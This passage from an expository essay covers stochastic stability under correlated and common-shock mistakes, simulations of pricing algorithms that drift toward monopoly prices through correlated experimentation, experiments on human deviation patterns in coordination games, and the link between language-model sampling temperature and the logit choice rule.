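When the two players in a game have different roles, one of them may lose very little by mistakenly departing from the risk-dominant equilibrium, so the reply needs more assumptions. Van Damme and Weibull prove that Young's results still hold if mistake rates shrink at comparable speeds across situations and players as mistakes become easier to avoid. They also show what can happen if the rates shrink at very different speeds.

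In one example, two populations prefer different equilibria and only one population makes mistakes. Upsetting the equilibrium that the error-free population prefers requires mistakes in two-thirds of a sample, while upsetting the other requires mistakes in only one-third. The error-free population's preferred equilibrium therefore prevails in the long run. If two firms' agents had to settle on a common standard, the firm with much more reliable agents could have the same advantage.

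The dispute is partly about whether departures from best response are exploration or slips. Agents that explore may do so less when they are earning well, which favours "all play 1". Agents that slip mayTry to avoid the harmful slips, which favours "all play 2". Neither account covers an outside fault that reaches many agents, because van Damme and Weibull assume that each player's slips are independent of the others', and a player's own care cannot prevent a common shock.

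### Adding a common shock

The effect of a common shock on the ten-player game follows from the rules above. Suppose players err independently with probability 0.01, as before, but in one period in a million all ten err at once. This shock moves play directly from either equilibrium to the other.

| | Independent mistakes only | With the common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving "all play 1" per period | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
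| Chance of leaving "all play 2" per period | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Long-run share of "all play 2" | almost 100% | 75% |

The shock adds the same amount to both exit probabilities, which increases the first modestly but multiplies the second by almost a million. If a shock hit one period in a billion, the system would still spend 99.95% of the time in "all play 2". If it hit one in 10,000, that share would fall to 50.5%.

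Tests of individual agents would not detect a shock this rare, because it raises each agent's error rate only from 1% to 1.0001%. Tests of pairs would do little better, because two agents would err together about 101 times in a million periods instead of 100, and the correlation between their errors would be about 0.0001.

Pairwise correlation is also the wrong thing to measure, because which outcome lasts depends on how often seven or more agents err at once. Suppose the extra joint errors came from separate shocks to each of the 45 pairs of players, each with probability one in a million. Any two agents' errors would be almost as correlated as before, but the players would still spend less than a millionth of the time at "all play 1".

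If the probability of a common shock stays proportional to p as the noise vanishes, both exits eventually depend on the shock alone, because p is much larger than p⁴ or p⁷. Each equilibrium is then one event away from the other. The two shares approach one half, so neither equilibrium is selected.

The original selection survives in the limit only if the probability of the shock falls faster than p⁴, the order of the probability that four independent mistakes coincide. Assuming independence guarantees this, but there is no reason to expect it when two agents run on the same faulty update.

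The result also depends on what the shock does. In the next table, the probability of the shock is still one in a million when p is 1%, and in the last column it is proportional to p.

| What happens in a shock | Share of "all play 2" at p = 1% | Share as p goes to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone errs | 75% | 50% |
| Each player errs with probability ½ | 94% | 83% |
| Everyone plays action 1 | 67% | 0% |
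| Everyone plays action 2 | almost 100% | 100% |
| The same five players err | 99.97% | 100% |

A fault that pushes every agent towards action 1 reverses the selection in the limit, because it can end "all play 2" but never "all play 1". A fault that reaches only five agents can end "all play 1" but not "all play 2", so it reinforces the selection of the lower-payoff outcome. The failures of a model that runs half the agents could therefore have the opposite effect from the failures of a model that runs them all.

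Mild shocks matter much less. If a shock raises each player's error rate to only 10% for one period, four or more players err in about 1.3% of shocks, and seven or more in about 0.001%. Even in the limit, the players then spend more than 99.9% of the time at "all play 2".

Whether players update together or one at a time also matters. If one randomly chosen player updates in each period, a shock that lasts one period can affect only that player. A shock must last long enough for four different players to update wrongly to upset "all play 1", and long enough for six to upset "all play 2". Staggered updates therefore protect the group from brief faults, but not from one that lasts for days.

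### Joint moves and shocks to payoffs

No published theorem seems to identify which outcome lasts under an arbitrary pattern of correlated mistakes. In two related lines of work, players can change strategies together, but for reasons other than a shared error.

Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, considers players who move together because they all gain. In standard models, two simultaneous departures are far rarer than one, even when the pair would benefit and the lone player would lose. Newton instead makes profitable joint moves more likely than unprofitable single errors.

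The example is a marriage market with one man and several women, though Newton notes that the same game can describe a property company and a builder. Suppose one company faces several builders. A contract can give the company 5 and the builder 1, give each 3, or give the company 1 and the builder 5. If several builders offer the same terms, each is equally likely to get the contract.

Counting single mistakes selects the equal split when there is one builder, but with three it selects the contract that is worst for the company, even though one would expect competition between builders to help the company. Builders who have to share the work earn little on average, so a few mistaken offers from the company are enough to make them try different terms. If a profitable move by two players has probability of order ε and an unprofitable single error has probability of order ε², the equal split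 is selected again. If single errors are rarer still, the company's favourite contract is selected.

In the 8-and-6 game, a group of at least eight can gain by leaving "all play 2" together, since each member then earns at least 8 × 7 = 56 from the nine games instead of 54. No group can gain by leaving "all play 1". Deliberate joint moves therefore favour only the better-paying outcome, whereas a shock that makes everyone err moves play in both directions. Agents that can communicate might move together deliberately, and agents with a common flaw might err together. Both would look like sudden, coordinated changes to someone who saw only the actions.

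The other line of work concerns shocks to payoffs. Fudenberg and Harris (1992) studied these shocks in symmetric games with two players and two actions, and *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) extended their model to any finite number of players and actions. Both use replicator dynamics, in which an action spreads when it earns more than the population's average, for example because agents imitate those who are doing well.

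Cabrales separates two sources of noise. New agents who choose at random do so independently, so in a very large population their effects average out into a steady drift. A change in demand or in a technology's running costs simultaneously affects everyone using a given action, so its effect does not average out.

In two-player, two-action games, these aggregate shocks select the same equilibrium as independent mistakes do. They would therefore favour "all play 2", even though they affect everyone together. A payoff shock changes what agents play only if it is large enough to make the other action look better, whereas a common error that makes agents ignore payoffs has no such threshold. The shock has to overcome a payoff difference of 4 at "all play 1" and 6 at "all play 2". When shocks are usually small, one large enough to overcome the difference of 6 is much rarer.

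With more players, aggregate shocks and independent mistakes can select different outcomes. In Cabrales's example, groups of N players each choose an effort of 1 or 2, and a player receives

a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort).

Let a = 3 and b = 1. Everyone gets 4 if all choose high effort and 2 if all choose low effort. In groups of ten, high effort is worthwhile only if more than about 88.5% of the population chooses it, because one low choice removes the benefit of high effort for the whole group. Leaving the high-effort equilibrium therefore takes far fewer mistakes than reaching it, so low effort is the outcome that lasts when mistakes are independent.

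Aggregate shocks select high effort. A player who drops to low effort when everyone else is working hard loses 2, while a player who tries high effort alone loses 1, so it takes a larger change in payoffs to start a move away from high effort than toward it. This comparison doesn't depend on the size of the group. Cabrales proves that, as shocks and mutation rates become small, high effort is selected whenever a is more than 2b.

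Some predictions hold under both sources of noise even if the payoff shocks don't shrink to zero. Cabrales considers repeatedly removing actions that always do worse than some alternative, and proves that the removed actions become rare in the long run if mutations are rare and the variance of the payoff shocks is below a certain bound. This bound is lower when an action is only slightly worse than its alternative. Like the earlier guarantee for games solvable by elimination, the result is strongest when elimination leaves players few actions.

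### How long the long run takes

A long-run share is of little use if the system won't run long enough to reach it. In the ten-player game with independent mistakes at 1%, play that starts at "all play 1" takes about 500,000 periods on average to leave. That is 14 hours if the agents update ten times a second, but nearly 1,400 years if they update once a day. Over 10,000 periods, the agents have a 98% chance of never leaving. Leaving "all play 2" takes about 850 billion periods on average, or about 2,700 years at ten updates a second.

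The waits grow extremely fast as players are added, because the required number of mistakes rises in proportion to the number of players. The table keeps p at 1%, and the last column adds the one-in-a-million shock that makes everyone err.

| Players | Mistakes needed to leave "all play 1" | Mistakes needed to leave "all play 2" | Average wait to leave "all play 1", no shocks | Share of "all play 2" with shocks |
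|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 500,000 periods | 75% |
| 20 | 8 | 13 | about 90 billion periods | 50% |
| 100 | 40 | 61 | about 10⁵² periods | 50% |

With 100 players and independent mistakes, the starting point in practice determines the outcome. Common shocks shorten the wait to leave either equilibrium to about a million periods, and independent mistakes then have almost no influence on the shares. In large groups, even very rare common shocks can therefore matter more than all the agents' ordinary errors.

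Newton cites work by the economist Glenn Ellison on these very long waits. Ellison and others later found that the waits can be much shorter when play can pass through a series of nearby outcomes, each a few mistakes from the last. Newton's joint moves can also shorten the waits, because a group that gains from a joint move has a reason to stick with it. A player who errs alone loses by it and normally goes back, so without joint moves many separate mistakes must coincide or follow one another.

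### Vanishing noise and growing populations

Some theorems let the mistake probability go to zero for a fixed number of players, while others first let the number of players grow. For two-action games in which agents update one at a time by noisy best response, Sandholm proves that both approaches give the same prediction under fairly mild conditions. Outside that class, the two predictions can differ.

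Sandholm illustrates this with agents who copy successful others and occasionally pick an action at random. An agent earns 1 when it meets another with the same action. When their actions differ, the agent using action 1 earns 3 and the other earns 2. The only equilibrium has two-thirds of the agents on action 1.

With 100 agents and a mutation parameter of 0.1, the share of agents playing action 1 stays around 64%. With 10,000 agents, the share stays much closer to 63%, and if mutations then become rarer, play approaches the equilibrium. But if mutations become very rare while the population stays at 100, all agents play action 1 most of the time. They all play it 5% of the time when the parameter is 10⁻⁵ and 83% of the time when it is 10⁻⁷.

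The state in which everyone plays action 1 is not an equilibrium, since a lone agent would gain by switching to action 0. However, agents who only copy others can't discover an action that nobody uses. Chance fluctuations occasionally bring the whole population to action 1, and it can then leave only through a mutation. If mutations are rarer than those fluctuations, the population spends most of its time at action 1, waiting for a mutation. Sandholm suggests that the large-population prediction is more likely to be relevant in economic settings, where mutations may not be especially rare.

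Miękisz describes a similar reversal in a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo. Each player meets one random opponent per period, and the action that earned more on average that period spreads. A few players using the better-paying equilibrium's action may meet one another and do very well, so a small number of mistakes can be enough to reach that equilibrium. It is therefore stochastically stable as mistakes vanish in a sufficiently large population of fixed size. But if the mistake rate stays fixed at a low level and the population grows, the risk-dominant equilibrium eventually takes over, because lucky meetings among a few players no longer move the averages.

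Common shocks create the same difficulty in the 8-and-6 game. Suppose everyone errs together with probability p⁵. With ten players, this is rarer than four independent mistakes when p is small, so "all play 2" is still selected as p goes to zero. With 20 players, leaving "all play 1" takes eight independent mistakes, which are rarer than the shock, so play spends equal time at the two equilibria. For any shock whose probability is a fixed power of p, the same happens in a large enough population.

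## Simulations of pricing algorithms whose experiments become correlated

The proofs so far assume that players know which action is best against what the others are doing. Sellers often don't know this, so many use an algorithm that tries different prices, records the profit from each and gradually favours the most profitable. Testing means deliberately departing from the price that currently looks best, which can affect play much as mistakes do. If two competing sellers' tests become correlated, each misjudges how its own customers respond to price, and both may end up charging the monopoly price.

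### What a seller learns from correlated tests

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

10 − 2 × own price + 1 × rival's price.

The best response to a rival's price q is (10 + q)/4, so at the Nash equilibrium both sellers charge 3.33. A single owner of both sellers would charge 5. The table gives one seller's profit at these two prices.

| | Rival charges 3.33 | Rival charges 5 |
|---|---|---|
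| Seller charges 3.33 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| Seller charges 5 | 16.7 | 25.0 |

The lower price is better for a seller whatever the rival does, but both earn more if both charge 5.

Now suppose that each seller ignores the rival and fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. Both currently charge 4, sell 6 and earn 24. If one tests 4.10 while the other stays at 4, its sales fall to 5.8 and its profit to 23.78, so it learns correctly that a higher price lowers its profit. If both test 4.10 at once, sales fall only to 5.9 and profit rises to 24.19. Each seller then attributes the small loss of sales to its own price change, and underestimates by half how sensitive its customers are to its price.

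More generally, let A be the average change in the rival's price when a seller raises its own by 1 in a test. The seller then estimates a slope of 2 − A instead of 2. If both charge p, each sells 10 − p. A small increase x appears to gain (10 − p)x on existing sales and lose (2 − A)px through lost sales. These balance when

p = 10/(3 − A).

| A | Slope the seller estimates | Long-run price | Profit per seller |
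|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent tests) | 2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 (perfectly correlated tests) | 1 | 5 | 25 |

When the sellers' price tests are independent, they reach the Nash price even though their model of demand leaves out the rival, because the rival's price changes add scatter around the fitted line but don't change its slope.

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, prove a general version of this result for sellers who keep testing prices slightly above and below their current one and move part of the way towards the price that looks best. Their theorem covers the example when 0 ≤ A < 1. They also explain that tests could become correlated without any agreement, because marketplaces limit how often software may change prices, repricing services update many clients' prices on a common schedule, and events such as Black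 Friday move many prices at once.

A shared schedule can affect the long-run price even if it only partly controls the tests. Suppose a shared signal is on half the time, and each seller tests a higher price with probability 80% when it is on and 20% when it is off, so each tests a higher price half the time overall. Then A is 0.36 and the long-run price is 3.79, about 14% above the Nash price.

A seller who observes every rival's price and includes it in the estimate avoids the bias, even if all the tests are correlated. Observing only some rivals can reverse the bias. Light and Wang describe small sellers who track one large seller but not each other. Once a small seller has accounted for the large seller's price, the other small sellers' remaining price movements can go in the opposite direction to its own. The small seller then overestimates how sensitive its customers are, and prices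 may fall below the Nash level.

### Algorithms that choose their own tests

The example took A as given, but Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated sellers whose algorithms decide which prices to test, so any correlation has to arise from the algorithms. In every period, each of two sellers chooses among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 and sells 0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price. The Nash price is 0.40 and the joint monopoly price is 0.80. Each seller sees only its own profit, with random noise added.

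Both sellers run an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. In its basic form, it gives each price the score

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the current period and n is how often the seller has tried that price. The seller charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, so it returns to them from time to time. Chance enters the choice only when scores tie. The main simulations used a version that adjusts the bonus to how much profits vary and drops prices that look clearly worse than others.

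Hansen and colleagues varied the noise and ran each setting 500 times for 2 million periods. The table covers the last 1,000 periods. For comparison, a seller earns about 0.19 per period when both charge the monopoly price.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Range of the noise | Median price | Runs in which the sellers' prices differed by less than a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | ±10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 1/5 | ±5 | 0.45 | 4% |
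| 1/2.5 | ±2.5 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | ±1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | ±0.4 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 5 | ±0.2 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 10 | ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

When profits are very noisy, the sellers' prices are almost unrelated and stay fairly close to the Nash level. When there is little noise, the prices move together and approach the monopoly level, although neither seller is best-responding there. The best response to a rival's price of 0.75 is about 0.52. In the least noisy setting, each seller earned only 81% of what it could have earned against its rival's actual prices.

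This table doesn't prove that correlation is responsible, because noise also makes learning harder. In the noisiest setting, even an algorithm that set both prices reached only 0.66 instead of 0.80. Two further simulations separate the explanations. In one, each seller picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charged the price with the best average profit, which kept their tests independent. The median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. In the other, one seller ran UCB and its rival instantly copied every price. At every noise level, the median price was within 0.02 of what an algorithm that set both prices reached.

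Hansen and colleagues also prove that correlation is unavoidable in a simple case with two prices and no noise. The profits in the first table show why:

1. In the first two periods, each seller tries each price once. If they go in the same order, each records 22.2 for the low price and 25 for the high one. If they go in opposite orders, each records 27.8 and 16.7.
2. Either way, the two sellers now have identical records. Since they follow the same rule, they choose the same price in period 3.
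3. They then earn the same profit, so their records stay identical and they match in every later period.
4. From then on, a seller never sees what happens when it alone charges less. It compares 25 with 22.2, and the share of periods in which it charges the low price shrinks to zero.

Noise in demand helps customers here by giving the sellers different records. One seller then tries the low price alone and finds that this raises its profit. But if the sellers start by trying the prices in the same order and every shock changes both profits by the same amount, their records stay identical and they keep charging the same price.

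The protection may also disappear if the noise fades. In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues started the noise at the same level but let it shrink over time. The median price rose to 0.74, compared with 0.48 under constant noise.

### Independent tests must continue

The UCB result depends on how little randomness the algorithm has. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) examines a wide range of learning rules in the same two-price game. When both sellers use the same deterministic rule, they always end up at the high price. When both keep choosing at random a fixed share of the time, they never stay at the high price in the long run. If the randomness fades as they learn, the outcome can depend on chance events. Slight randomness, such as in how UCB breaks ties, may not prevent high prices.

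The permanently random rule would benefit customers, but a seller has little reason to choose it because it never stops testing bad prices. A seller without competitors would do better with either of the other rules.

Independent tests at the beginning are not enough either. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers who first post independent random prices, then repeatedly charge whatever price looks best according to a line fitted to all their past prices and sales. In the demand example, suppose the initial prices average 3 for both sellers. With no correlation yet, each estimates the right slope and raises its price to 3.25, the best response to 3. Both sellers' prices are now higher than their test averages, so the two prices are correlated over the whole record. Each seller therefore underestimates how sensitive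 its customers are to price and raises its price again.

Baek and colleagues prove that if the initial tests are very small and the process runs long enough, these sellers approach the monopoly price of 5. If the initial prices average 4, the sellers end up near 4. Larger initial tests move prices towards the Nash level because they add more uncorrelated data to each record. Light and Wang's sellers avoid the problem by using only recent data and continuing to test independently.

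Sellers' behaviour can also become correlated through the timing of their updates. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied the probability q that when one seller updates its price, the other updates too. Their sellers use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each price's value and shifts it a little towards each new result. In the simplest version, where the sellers observe nothing about each other, prices stayed near the competitive level when q was low and rose as q increased.

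With two prices, the mechanism is a cycle. While both sellers charge the low price, their estimate of its value gradually falls below their estimate for the high price. If they update together, both can switch to the high price and find it profitable. If they update separately, the other seller undercuts the first to switch, which then returns to the low price. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by making two sellers update together for 100,000 updates and then independently. The sellers stopped alternating between high and low prices and charged the low price most of the time.

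These Q-learners also kept testing random prices at a constant rate. This would have prevented high prices under the rules that Douglas and colleagues studied, but it did not do so here. A likely reason is that those rules average all past profits, while Q-learning with a fixed learning rate gives old results less and less weight, so the sellers' estimates can stop reflecting that undercutting was profitable.

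In other versions, where Q-learners saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, high prices again depended on updating together. When they saw the rival's current price, high prices persisted even with independent updates, and sellers responded to a price cut with what looked like punishment followed by a return to high prices. Economists disagree about whether such responses explain the high prices. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishment to simultaneous experiments and slow learning.

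### When noise makes the outcome worse

Noise does not always favour competition. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning traders that are given an asset's true value and profit by trading on it. Aggressive trading moves the price towards that value and reduces each trader's profit, so they earn more as a group if they all hold back. Other investors add noise by trading for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

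When there was little noise and prices responded weakly to information, the traders learned to hold back until the price strayed too far from its expected level, and then to trade aggressively. The threat of this response kept them restrained. More noise weakened this restraint, because noise makes it harder to tell whether a rival or a random order has moved the price.

The traders also held back when there was a lot of noise, but for a different reason, and more noise made them hold back more. Suppose a cautious strategy always earns 5, while an aggressive one earns 16 or −4 with equal probability, or 6 on average. An algorithm values the aggressive strategy at 6 and gives each new result half the weight. After one loss, its estimate falls to 1 and it switches to the cautious strategy. It then rarely tries the aggressive one again, so the estimate stays too low. After one gain, the estimate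 rises to 11, but the algorithm keeps using the aggressive strategy, so a loss on the next trade would lower the estimate to 3.5. Noise can therefore make the algorithm too cautious, because underestimates of the aggressive strategy last longer than overestimates.

This is closer to a shared bias than to correlated testing. Each trader would learn the same wrong lesson on its own, so making their tests independent would not remove the error. All the traders in these simulations ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues consider this uniformity helpful to both kinds of restraint, but not strictly necessary.

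### Correlated errors about customers

Sellers can benefit from correlated errors without running any price tests. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, consider two firms that each use a model to predict whether a customer will pay the full price. Each firm offers a discount to customers who its model predicts won't pay the full price.

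Suppose each model is right 80% of the time. A customer willing to pay the full price gets a discount only if at least one model errs, which happens 36% of the time if the errors are independent and 20% of the time if the models always err together. A customer who would buy only at a discount has a 96% chance of being offered one if the errors are independent and an 80% chance if they coincide. Both kinds of customer are worse off when the errors coincide, although neither model has become less accurate. Jo and colleagues prove that greater correlation always harms consumers in their model, as long as both firms act on the predictions they receive.

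Correlation makes a rival less likely to undercut a firm's full price, which can benefit the firm more than greater accuracy would. Suppose three-quarters of customers would pay the full price, a full-price sale earns three times as much as a discounted one, and 10% of the customers willing to pay full price would buy from the more expensive firm when offered both prices. Under the payoff rules in the paper, two firms that share a 60%-accurate model each earn slightly more than they would with independent 70%-accurate models, and neither gains by switching models alone.

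Jo and colleagues found the same trade-off when using census data to predict which Californians earn more than $50,000. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler method, but two firms' predictions were less similar when both used forests. When the full price was much more profitable and customers were sensitive to price, both firms earned more if both chose logistic regression. Correlation among AI agents' errors may therefore persist because the firms that deploy them gain from it.

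### How far the simulations carry over

Hansen and colleagues found the same pattern when they used logit demand instead of linear demand, so that customers choose among products with probabilities that depend on price. Baek and colleagues simulated a market with more than two sellers, rentals in the Boston area, with 801 representative homes, each priced separately, and 920 types of household. They set the costs so that actual rents were the Nash equilibrium. After 50 rounds of tests and 450 of pricing, the median rent was above that level for most of the starting prices they tried, and in some cases it approached the monopoly level, about 25% above the equilibrium. Every landlord used the same kind of algorithm, so the simulation gives little evidence about markets where methods differ.

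The time needed is a more serious problem for the UCB simulations. Hansen and colleagues suggest 15 minutes as one possible length for a period. At that length, 2 million periods take 57 years, and demand would not stay the same for that long. The fitted-line algorithms are much faster. In the Boston simulation, most of the increase came within the first 50 rounds of pricing.

These studies show that two algorithms can each work well for a lone seller and still mislead both sellers when they compete. They don't support a general claim that learning algorithms raise prices, because the outcome depends heavily on the algorithm, as the contrast between UCB and random testing shows. Baek and colleagues also cite a proof that several other standard learning algorithms converge to the Nash equilibrium in repeated price competition.

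Another objection is that sellers could watch their rivals' prices. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate from the mid-2010s that only 2.4% of sellers of popular products on Amazon used algorithms that did so. Wider monitoring would reduce the bias from leaving those prices out, but Conjeaud and colleagues' results suggest it could also help sellers sustain high prices in another way.

Evidence from real markets is suggestive at best. Hansen and colleagues measured the correlation between the top two sellers' prices for each of 830 Amazon products. The correlations clustered near 0 and near 1, much as in the simulations. Products with the steadiest demand, judged by how regularly new reviews appeared, tended to have more correlated prices, and their top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers. But Hansen and colleagues couldn't see which sellers used algorithms, or what their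 costs were. The median correlation was 0.54 when neither of the top two sellers appeared on an earlier study's list of likely algorithmic sellers, and 0.14 when both did. That list covers sellers who seem to react to rivals' prices, so it may miss the kind of algorithm in the simulations, but these figures give no sign that algorithms caused the high correlations.

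## Experiments on the form that mistakes take

The theorems about best-response dynamics make assumptions about single mistakes as well as about how different players' mistakes coincide. They assume that mistakes are rare, and that either all mistakes are equally likely or those that lose more payoff are less likely. Most also assume that each mistake is independent of earlier ones, so a player who errs now is no more likely to err next time. In simple coordination games, people's mistakes are rare and partly fit the second assumption, but many people repeat their mistakes. Language models can violate all three assumptions, because prompt details unrelated to payoffs sometimes determine their choice almost completely.

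### How often people miss the best response

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had 240 people play coordination games in 12 groups of 20. In each of 200 rounds, each player chose # or & and earned more when more of the other 19 chose the same symbol. Some players preferred that everyone choose #, and the rest preferred &. In the first of three versions, 11 players earned 57 points if everyone chose # and 43 if everyone chose &, while the other nine earned 33 and 67 in those cases. Players saw how many people had chosen each symbol in the previous round, and for most of the session they had ten seconds to choose.

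About 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found 96% in a similar game played on a network.

A mistake that is rare for one person can be common in a group. If 20 people each err independently 7.6% of the time, at least one errs in about four rounds out of five. In all of Lim and Neary's sessions, play settled on an equilibrium and later left it. Groups crossed from one equilibrium's basin of attraction to another's between 5 and 27 times in 200 rounds.

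*Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) shows that two mistakes can be enough to lead a whole group to the same choice. Twenty players sit in a circle and choose red or blue. Each earns 1 for each of the four nearest players, two on either side, who choose the same colour, plus 1 for choosing their own favourite. The favourites alternate around the circle. If everyone chooses their favourite, each earns 3 and would get 2 by switching, so nobody switches. But if the two blue-lovers on either side of one red-lover choose red by mistake, the next blue-lover on each side now does better with red. The change then spreads around the circle until everyone chooses red, and every step after the first two mistakes is a best response.

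In the experiments, 96% of choices were best responses, yet a model without mistakes failed to predict where the groups ended up. Adding random mistakes improved its predictions considerably. The results also supported the hypothesis that mistakes with a pattern can lead a group to a quite different outcome than random mistakes do.

These high rates of best response are probably partly due to the setting, since the players only had to react to what others had just done. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2021) compared people's choices with their own stated values and beliefs, and found that only just over half of the choices were best responses.

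### Whether people make costly mistakes less often

Mäs and Nax found that people deviated less often when deviating would lose them more, as the logit rule assumes. Lim and Neary concluded that their data do not fit the logit rule. In their analysis, people deviated less when the best response had a higher payoff, but the payoff from deviating made no clear difference. They also found that deviations were "directed", meaning that people mostly deviated towards the symbol they preferred.

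The table gives their deviation rates, followed in brackets by the points a player would lose by deviating when everyone else agrees.

| Best response | Player prefers | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | # | 2.3% (57) | 1.4% (58) | 6.5% (58) |
| # | & | 20.9% (33) | 18.4% (29) | 34.8% (20) |
| & | # | 15.8% (43) | 78.6% (42) | 12.6% (42) |
| & | & | 9.4% (67) | 4.8% (71) | 1.5% (80) |

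People who dislike an equilibrium also have less to lose by leaving it, so directed deviations look much like mistakes that lose little payoff here. In Game 3, a logit rule with λ = 0.05 would give rates of about 5%, 27%, 11% and 2%, in the order of the table, which are close to the observed rates. The comparison is rough because the observed rates include rounds in which the others did not all agree.

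Lim and Neary's statistical analysis can't fully separate the two explanations either. Each extra player on # raises the payoff to # and lowers the payoff to & by fixed amounts, so within one group, and for a given best response, neither payoff changes without the other. The analysis therefore has to compare different groups and different symbols, where people's intentions also differ.

The 78.6% deviation rate in Game 2 can't come from logit mistakes, because under the logit rule a player never chooses the worse of two actions more than half the time. The players who deviated were probably holding out for #. Twelve of the 20 players preferred # in that game, and if 79% of them choose it, # becomes their best response again in the next round. The situation that produced this rate arose in at most about 12% of rounds, because the overall deviation rate in Game 2 was only 5.7%.

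Whether deviations are intentional can change which outcome lasts. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, study two populations that bargain over how to divide a sum. With ordinary logit mistakes, the lasting division is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If people only deviate towards divisions that would benefit them, the lasting division is more equal. Under the ordinary logit rule, some moves away from an equal split happen because the side that will lose from the change makes the mistakes, and these moves can't happen when deviations are intentional.

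A theory that describes single mistakes well may still predict the group's behavior poorly. Lim and Neary worked out which equilibrium each theory selects in the long run and reported where their groups eventually settled.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | & | # | # |
| Logit rule | & | # | & |
| Directed deviations only | & | & | & |
| Where groups settled | & | # | # |

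The theory that treats all mistakes as equally likely describes individual behavior worst, but it predicted the outcome correctly in all three games. This may be luck, since there were four sessions per game and only 200 rounds, and groups that started near one equilibrium may not have had time to reach the one that lasts.

A person's mistake rate in a game also depends on the other games they play. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) found that people coordinated more often when the games' payoffs came from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to imprecise perception of the payoffs. A λ estimated in one set of games may therefore not apply when the same person plays the same game in another set.

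### Whether people repeat their mistakes

In Lim and Neary's Game 2, players deviated 3% of the time in the round after a best response, compared with 46% in the round after a deviation. The pattern was similar in the other games. Deviations two rounds in a row were therefore about eight times as common in Game 2 as they would be if deviations were independent from round to round.

The repetition can arise in two ways. People may deviate on purpose and persist for a few rounds. Some players wrote in exit surveys that they had wanted to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome. Alternatively, some people may deviate more often than others. Suppose that one player in ten deviates half the time, the rest deviate 1% of the time, and each choice is independent of the player's earlier ones. The deviation rate is then 5.9% overall, 43% after a deviation, and 3.6% after a best response.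 These rates nearly match those in Game 2, although no player in the example tends to persist.

Mäs and Nax found clear differences between individuals but little sign that deviations clustered in time. Their players didn't know the shape of the network or what others earned. This would have made signalling harder, which may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

Lim and Neary also found that people deviated less as the session went on. This fits McKelvey and Palfrey's expectation that experience makes play more precise. It also means a group can get stuck wherever it is when the mistakes fade, so a theory with a constant mistake rate may overstate how easily the group moves later.

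### Wrong choices and wrong beliefs

A player can make a mistake by choosing badly given their beliefs or by choosing well given a false belief. The logit rule in quantal response equilibrium allows only for the first kind of mistake. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, separated the two by asking people both how they would play and what they expected the other player to do.

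Player 1 tried to match player 2's action, and player 2 tried to avoid a match. Player 1 earned X for one of the two possible matches, and every other prize was 20. The experiment used six values of X. People played each game several times without feedback, so they couldn't learn from the results.

When people's beliefs made an action look better, they chose it more often, as the logit rule predicts. But in every game, Friedman and Ward found a range of beliefs for which player 1 chose the worse action more than half the time. In these cases, the worse action was the safer one. Suppose X is 80 and player 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that player 2 will choose the action that makes the large prize possible. Going for the large prize earns 24 points on average and the alternative earns 14, but going for the large prize earns nothing 70% of the time. Friedman and Ward show that people would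 choose this way if each extra point mattered less to them than the last. Since the points were chances of winning a prize, ordinary risk aversion about money doesn't explain it.

Player 2's main problem was false beliefs. When X was large, they expected player 1 to go for the large prize almost every time, but player 1's choices stayed fairly close to half and half. Friedman and Ward then calculated how people would have played if they had best-responded to their stated beliefs, and how they would have played if their beliefs had been correct. Neither calculation reproduced the data. In the same game, noise in choices mattered more for player 1 and noise in beliefs mattered more for player 2.

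In the usual model of best-response dynamics, false beliefs matter less because players can see what others just did. For AI agents that learn about each other through late or garbled messages, false beliefs could be the larger problem, and making the agents better at choosing wouldn't correct them.

### What temperature does to a language model's choice

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software then draws a token with probability

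P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the sampling temperature. This has the same form as the logit rule, with scores in place of payoffs and 1/T in place of λ. At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own distribution. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and at T = 0 the software always takes that token.

The important difference is that the score needn't follow the payoff. Suppose a model answers with one of two letters, and one letter's score is 1 higher than the other's. The table shows how often the model makes a mistake, depending on which letter scores higher.

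| Temperature | Mistakes if the right letter scores higher | Mistakes if the wrong letter scores higher |
|---|---|---|
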